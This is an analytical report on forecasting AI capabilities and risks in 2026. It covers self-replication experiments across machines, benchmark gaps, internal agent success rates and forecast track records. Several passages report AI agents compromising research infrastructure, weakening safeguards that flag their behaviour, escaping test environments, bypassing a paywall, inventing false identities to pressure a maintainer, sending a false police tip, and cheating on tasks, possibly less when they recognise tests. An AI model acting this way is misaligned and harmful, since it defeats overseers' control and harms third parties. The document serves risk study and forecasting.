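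In the leading commercial models, the ability to break in matured before the ability to replicate. All of them broke in at high rates, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy in a combined 132 runs. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did so in 33% of its runs. Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 16% with Opus 4.5 that November and 81% with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A forecast of replication based on hacking scores in 2025 would have been too early, while one extrapolated from the OpenAI models' repeated failures would have been too late.

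The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on one machine, and in 2 hours and 41 minutes it and its copies spread to three more machines, with the four machines spanning three continents. The critics had objected to Anthropic's October experiments because the controlling model ran elsewhere. In this run, each copy ran on the machine where it was installed and launched the next attack from there, so the objection doesn't apply, though it does apply to the Claude and GPT results because those models installed copies of Qwen rather than of themselves.

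If replication requires only a self-contained copy that can copy itself again, these results show that AI models could replicate by May 2026. However, the conditions were very easy. Each target had a single, simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers had already equipped it with suitable processors. They also stopped the experiment after the third copy. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model could pay for computers or keep its copies running for months while people tried to remove them.

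*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark that preserves part of this distinction by grading a model's ability to copy itself and the copies' ability to persist on separate scales. A forecaster could then see whether persistence was lagging behind, which would not be visible from a single replication score.

Developers have given replication less weight in their safety frameworks. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and had dropped it from its safeguard thresholds by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. This may be reasonable, since copying alone does little damage, but it means a model's release is no longer much evidence that it can't replicate.

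### What the tests miss

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) report in *Bench-2-CoP* that general benchmarks don't cover replication at all. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists as relevant to serious risks. They checked the method against a sample of 597 questions that people had labelled.

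On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The other 20 categories, including autonomy, made up the remaining 7.2%. No question tested self-replication, evading human oversight or developing AI autonomously. The researchers included Humanity's Last Exam to see whether newer tests did better, but it had no questions on them either.

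The choice of benchmarks explains some of this. All six consist mainly of questions and answers, and nearly nine tenths of the questions came from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and BBQ, a test of social bias. Prandi and colleagues left out programming benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, although programming is closer to what an autonomous system does than answering exam questions is. The zero they found therefore shows that a large number of questions is weak evidence of breadth, but it doesn't apply to the tests of long tasks that developers rely on in 2026.

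A benchmark can also predict an ability that it doesn't test. If models that score well on mathematics are also good at self-replication, mathematics scores can help forecast it. Forecasters can establish such a link only by comparing general benchmark scores with results from direct tests, so the quality of those tests limits the quality of the forecast.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including replication and strategic deception. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and how much external validity it had. No study received a high rating for external validity.

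Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on replication "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed disagreed. Pan and colleagues had reported that a model could copy itself. (Air and colleagues give its success rate as 70%, with direct access to the target computer.) Uuk and colleagues counted the other study, RepliBench, as evidence against the capability because models fell short on some of its tasks. They observe that RepliBench tested breadth, with many separate tasks, while the other study tested depth, with a few integrated scenarios. The two approaches led to opposite conclusions about the same capability, although RepliBench included obstacles that direct access removed in the other study.

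"Speculative" is a judgement about the evidence, not an estimate of how likely replication is. The rating could also easily change because it rests on only two studies. Air and colleagues' experiment came too late for the review, but adding it as a second study in favour could raise the rating to "Weakly plausible" under the review's rules.

The larger problem is that Uuk and colleagues assessed only systems available up to mid-2025. They warn that their ratings are not an upper bound on what more capable systems might do. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, eight months before any model completed The Last Ones. The review is good evidence that researchers had not proved these dangers by August 2025, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

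Their criticism of external validity has held up better. They included one of METR's time-horizon studies as evidence that models can act autonomously, but pointed out that success at programming doesn't show that a model can do dangerous tasks in other fields. The AISI and replication tests more closely resemble the harmful acts, but they still used artificial targets that nobody was defending.

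Better experiments can close only part of this gap. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers who act responsibly may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities with high external validity, since the most realistic test of replication would be to release a self-copying system on the open internet. Cyber tests have more room to improve. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. Zero Energy lacked such responses, so these models' performance against active defenders is still unmeasured.

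## Records of AI at work and of unplanned actions

In a simulated network, testers choose every task and nothing real depends on the outcome. AI companies also have evidence from records of their own research, where agents work all day on tasks that people need done. These records come closer to autonomous AI research than any benchmark, and they include actions that nobody asked for. But the companies decide what to count and what to publish.

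### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, which are models that write and run programs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company scores these agents. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier can't establish.

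OpenAI published a follow-up in November, using an updated method. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate without human intervention roughly doubled on tasks that take a person two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks that take four to eight. The table gives these rates and rough time horizons, estimated by assigning each group of tasks the geometric mean of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two points.

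| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours finished unaided | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours finished unaided | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR finds on its own tasks. The 80% horizon barely changed, but it is so far below two hours that the estimate is little more than a guess.

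Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring had grown from none of the delegated work in March to 39% in October, the average success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report describes a notable increase in monitoring work. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks, which would probably lower the average.

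Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also distort the published success rate. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 35 clearly failed and 35 were uncertain, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

Counting only unaided successes probably understates what agents could do alone, because a researcher who steps in may be correcting a mistake the agent would have found itself. Researchers often intervened on longer tasks, including more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report.

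The 25% for serving code partly conflicts with the idea that agents fail mainly where no program can check their work, since people can test serving code. Judgment was still a weakness. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August, and researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the weakness may not last.

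### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, rather than a success rate. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders track the share, along with human oversight of agents and the use of computing power.

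Anthropic weights each task by the human working time it represents. If Claude led 20 one-hour tasks and people led one 60-hour project, Claude's share would be 25%, even though it led 20 of the 21 tasks. This weighting keeps many small tasks from dominating the result, but the result then depends on estimates of how long people would have taken.

Some of the ratings came from Claude. If Claude overrated its own contribution, the share would be inflated, and if a newer version that overrated it more did the later ratings, the growth would be inflated too. A bias large enough to turn 1% into 26% seems unlikely, but Anthropic could check by having people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

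Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are not comparable. If researchers give an agent only a few suitable tasks, it could succeed at nearly half of them and still do little of the company's research. Anthropic's figure also covers the work that isn't given to Claude, but it is a weaker measure of how often Claude fails.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd that extends Anthropic's trend. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Todd forecasts that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as those Claude already leads. If researchers delegated the easiest work first, the share of research Claude leads will grow more slowly as it approaches 100%.

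### Does more AI work mean faster progress?

Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, but that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

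In a common economic model, multiplying the amount of code by $k$ multiplies research output by $k^a$, where $a$ is the weight of coding in research and the other inputs stay the same. With $k = 8$ and $a = 0.5$, output rises by a factor of 2.8. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, $k$ is 4 and output only doubles. If $a$ is also 0.25 instead of 0.5, output rises by about 40%.

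METR tried to measure progress more directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports on an eleven-week investigation inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

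The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the confidence interval alone understates the uncertainty.

The estimate also depends on which models are included, and it falls to 1.4 when models from every developer are counted. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, and that unreleased models make the acceleration clearer. Outside forecasters who see only public benchmark scores would therefore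 tend to notice such a change late.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that progress without AI's help is about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. There was no comparison group of researchers working without AI. The estimate also assumes, as forecasts from the ECI do, that every point represents the same amount of progress.

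Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order, it said, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. Two facts make that somewhat easier. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.)

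Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower because it concerns well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and that it is uncertain how far the result applies to complex work. Anthropic's best models could be improving twice as fast as before at programming but hardly any faster at choosing what to study.

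METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but it also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. AI therefore appears to have sped up research well before it could do research alone, as the substitution model predicts when people supply the missing judgment.

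This makes it harder to tell when the risk began. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, also at METR, went further after reading the acceleration assessment, concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

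### Do benchmarks overstate how long a task AI can do?

Ramez Naam argues that records from inside companies contradict the best-known forecasts. He compares the 80% horizon implied by a model's benchmark scores, meaning the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, with its 80% horizon on real work. He finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast by the AI Futures Project, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

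Naam takes the internal horizons from OpenAI's November report and the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He gets the benchmark horizons less directly, by converting each model's ECI score into an equivalent METR horizon. For the best model on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that the company's two groups of tasks imply.

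If the smaller ratios, 33 and 41, are based on the same internal horizons as the larger ones, the converted horizons for the companies' own models are between six and seven hours. The larger ratios are about four times as high because they compare one company's work with the best model available anywhere. The smaller ratios are therefore fairer for judging whether benchmarks overstate performance at work.

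Naam lists three objections. One is that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. At roughly 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, it would take an error of about 25 points to produce a 33-fold gap. That is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The gap also remains without the index. Kinniment and colleagues put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours, which is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes that OpenAI's October results imply. (Some of OpenAI's agents may have run on weaker models, which would make this comparison too harsh.)

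Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of other companies. This could affect the 133-fold ratio, which uses the best model from any company, but it can't explain a gap between one model's benchmark scores and the same model's performance at work. Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released records as detailed as OpenAI's.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for the impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On a curve as steep as METR's for GPT-5, that alone makes the 80% horizon about five and a half times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.6 times shorter. If 20% are impossible, even a nearly perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

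METR's way of calculating the 80% horizon could explain much of the rest. According to the criticism described earlier, it overstates the horizon about tenfold, because METR's figure describes a task of typical difficulty, whereas OpenAI's success rates average over all tasks. Correcting for this would cut a 33-fold gap to about threefold. But it wouldn't affect the 18-fold gap at 50%, and assuming that 15% of tasks are impossible would reduce that gap only to about 11-fold.

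Some of that gap may come from how the two organisations measure human time. METR times people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the code, it will give the same job a shorter time, and the agent's horizon will look shorter too. The other likely cause, which Naam stresses, is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. He credits METR with working on this problem.

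At METR's recent doubling time, a constant 18-fold gap would delay a forecast by 15 months, and a 33-fold gap would delay it by 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The table of OpenAI's results shows similarly slow growth in the 80% horizon from March to October, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. Impossible tasks could partly explain this difference, since they limit how much further a high success rate can rise, however good the agents become.

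The faster growth at 50% is the more relevant trend for attackers with many possible targets. OpenAI's records give little reason to expect that systems will soon be reliable enough to stay hidden for months.

### Actions nobody asked for

Company records also show agents acting outside their instructions. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, following an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that agents had escaped their testing environments in at least 80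 incidents.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

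The cases differ in how much skill they required. Bot Mutiny describes one in which Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote totals from Georgia for a statistics project, without anyone asking it to. Anthropic said Claude had accessed no individual voter records. In a test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a much simpler act, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders.

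These incidents have high external validity because they happened on real systems. They can also reveal an ability early. OpenAI discovered that its infrastructure had been compromised 18 days before it reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability. However, the agents involved in the compromise may have run on another model.

But a count of incidents doesn't give a rate. Eighty escapes in 10,000 test runs would be 0.8%, while 80 in ten million would be 0.0008%. The Rundown AI reports an elevenfold increase in how long OpenAI's agents run each day, which could produce eleven times as many incidents even if the agents' behaviour didn't change. Better monitoring would also raise the count, while gaps in monitoring would hide cases. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip.

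### Capability and tendency

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. *Tendency* is how often it does something when it has the opportunity and nobody has asked it to. A rough estimate of unplanned harm needs both:

$$\text{expected incidents} = \text{opportunities} \times \text{chance it tries} \times \text{chance it succeeds}$$

Suppose two models each get a million opportunities to break into another computer. The stronger hacker tries in 0.01% of cases and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, which gives 80 break-ins. The weaker one tries in 1% of cases and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, which gives 1,000. A forecaster who compared only their hacking scores would wrongly expect more break-ins from the stronger hacker.

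Gray Swan, a security company, gave AI agents 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which each agent cheated. The rates, published in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), varied far more than the abilities of leading models usually do.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

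GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, yet it had broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every run, so its low rate can't come from a lack of ability. Knowing the developer isn't enough to predict a model's rate either, since the two Gemini models, both from Google, have rates that differ almost eightfold.

Five models are too few to show that stronger models cheat less. Earlier in 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a very capable model for its time, cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. If the two tests measure similar behaviour, OpenAI's models went from unusually high to very low rates of cheating within months, while their hacking ability rose. A change in training could cause such a drop and a later change could reverse it, and neither can be predicted from a trend in benchmark scores.

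Low rates may also be misleading, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Cheating on a task is much less extreme than attacking a network or copying itself, so a model that often cheats might never do either.

Testers could separate capability from tendency by running two versions of a scenario. In the first, they would tell the model to break out of its environment and help it as much as they could, and its success rate would measure capability. In the second, they would give it an ordinary task that was easier to finish by breaking out, and measure tendency by counting how often it tried. A model that always succeeds in the first version and never tries in the second could still be dangerous if an attacker controls it. If a model often tries but always fails, the next improvement in its hacking ability may make it dangerous, so a rising benchmark score for that model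 is an urgent warning.

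## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts recorded in advance are a stricter test of a predictor, because almost any rising score can look like a good one once the outcome is known. Enough of these forecasts can now be checked to compare the measures they were based on. Most predicted a benchmark score or a milestone in AI research rather than the date of a dangerous capability, so they mainly test how well trends were extrapolated.

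### Forecasting through a general score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to forecast a benchmark score by way of a measure of general ability. They compared six methods on 38 models. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computing power that went into its training. Two methods predict the benchmark score directly. The other four predict a general measure first and convert it into a score:

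$$z = c\,t + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e\,z + f)$$

Here $t$ is the release date (or the logarithm of computing power), $z$ is the general measure, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that the ECI also uses. The researchers fitted the four constants to past data. For $z$, they tried both the first principal component of the models' scores on other benchmarks and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

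To imitate real forecasting, they sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for the best models of each period, averaged over six benchmarks:

| Method | From release date | From computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
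| Through Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Through the first component | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

Using the first component as an intermediate step cut the error of forecasts based on release date by about a third. This supports using breadth to forecast, but it doesn't show that breadth predicts better than depth, because no method used a single hard benchmark as the intermediate step. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

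In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. They made one set of forecasts assuming a simple harness and another assuming the best public harness.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple harness | January 2026, best harness | Expected date of a high score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
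| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | – | 1, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

(The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best harness.)

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 as 81%. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for the best harness was therefore six points too high. That is a good result, since assuming no improvement on the 62.2% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached in its best harness would have been 19 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because it ignored the gains from reasoning models.

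Other forecasts for this benchmark were also too high. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected 88% by the end of that year.

The Cybench forecast matters more for autonomy-related risk, and it probably predicted slower progress than occurred. The evidence is indirect and comes from the AI Security Institute's (AISI) own set of hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every attempt. Each would take an expert at least eight hours. The RE-Bench forecast will be hard to prove wrong because its interval is nearly eight years wide.

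### Forecasts from the length of tasks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, which would grow to somewhat less than 20 hours at the long-run rate of slightly less than two doublings a year. Cotra then raised the figure because recent growth might have been faster.

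By 5 March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative. METR had since measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide to mean much on its own, but the model had also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

In November, METR reported a time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. But GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. The January median would then be too low by nearly two doublings, and the March guess only slightly too high. METR has changed its tasks since March, so neither comparison is exact.

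Cotra also questions whether the time horizon will still be meaningful for tasks this long. Several people can usefully divide up a month-long software project, but not a one-hour debugging job. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Even so, agents might be able to carry out a year-long operation without a year-long time horizon.

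AISI similarly underestimated the pace of progress on hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon on its hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

A forecast based on these figures would have put the first complete attack on The Last Ones, AISI's small simulated network, years too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute hacking tasks 80% of the time. The Last Ones would take a person about 20 hours, which is 6.2 doublings longer than 16 minutes. Models would reach that length in late 2029 with the eight-month doubling time, or in early 2028 with the shorter one. Mythos Preview completed the attack in April 2026.

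Much of this error comes from predicting when models will succeed reliably on a small budget. Onset requires only one success under generous conditions, which can come much earlier. AISI's trend describes tasks that a model completes 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI kept the budget low so that it could compare models over time. Mythos Preview completed the attack in only three of ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens for each.

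METR's 50% horizon would have given a better date. Two doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025 also reach 20 hours, in July 2026 if each takes four months or January 2027 if each takes seven. This calculation was made in hindsight and covers a single attack, and task length matched difficulty only loosely. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours but failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones.

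Time-horizon forecasts can also look wrong at first and more accurate later. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the accelerating growth in *AI 2027*, whose graph showed four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter was right to doubt the date, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later said the graph contained an error, but models had reached three hours by April 2026.

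### Forecasts of peak performance

The largest errors were in forecasts of hard problems. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including some that Todd made for a forecasting panel he had joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
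| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most but still far too low. He did not expect a score of 97% until 2030. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated progress.

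Forecasts of research mathematics were even less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Todd had thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. Depth on the first kind of problem carried over to the second much sooner than he expected.

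Todd gives two main reasons why he predicted progress that was too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. With steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like one from 10% to 12%.

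FrontierMath scores show how much this second mistake matters. The best score was 2% in November 2024 and 40% at the end of 2025. For September 2026, a straight line through those points gives about 64% and an S-shaped curve gives about 85%. The actual score was 94%. Todd did not have the 40% figure when he made his forecast. An S-shaped curve isn't always better, though, since one fitted to the early ARC-AGI-3 scores overshot the best November result in ARC Prize's own harness.

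Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more consistently than they did. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but it could not yet have proved too high. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue may still turn out to be too high. The SWE-bench Verified forecasts, which had deadlines in 2025 or at the start of 2026, were too high.

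The mathematics forecasts were wrong by years, as peak scores rose far faster than expected. Over the same period, scores on an established programming test fell slightly short of expectations. Assuming faster progress on every benchmark would therefore be a poor correction to the forecasts.

### The AI Futures Project changes its evidence

The AI Futures Project often publishes revised forecasts and explains what prompted the changes. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By August the group had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

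For most of the year the main milestone was the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates for this milestone. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed.

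Part of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast came from a lower requirement rather than from growth. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut this to one year. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

By August the group was calling the uncertainty over the required horizon a "huge" weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other methods, one using company revenue and one using *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If $u_0$ is the uplift now, $u^*$ is the uplift an automated coder would provide and $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

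$$d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives 21 months to reach the target, or May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which people dispute. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. The date moves to May 2029 with a present uplift of 1.2 and to September 2027 with one of 4.

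The latest revision, on 10 November, was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters said that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

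The biggest influence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model.

They then predicted the new date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave late 2027 or earlier, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027.

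METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the ECI, which measures breadth. That measure and records from inside the company therefore moved this forecast more than any test of depth or adaptability did. This is evidence about what persuades these forecasters, but it doesn't show who is right, because no superhuman AI researcher exists yet. The revision also relies heavily on one estimate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up, and says that both it and Anthropic's researchers are very unsure how to combine the evidence. If the true figure is near the low end of that range, the old model's error would be much smaller.

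### General scores beside attacks on two networks

None of these forecasts directly compares depth, breadth and adaptability as predictors of a dangerous act. The closest comparison is between models' general scores and their results on AISI's two simulated company networks, The Last Ones and the more secure Zero Energy. AISI ran both without active defenders.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
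|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared in 2026 | April | July | September | November |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | | | 98% | |
| ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's harness | | 7.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's adapter | | | 99.9% | 100% |
| 50% time horizon | | | about a working week | |
| ECI | | | | in the top two |
| The Last Ones, runs solved | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | | | |
| Zero Energy, runs solved | | none | 11 of 11 that finished | 12 of 12 |

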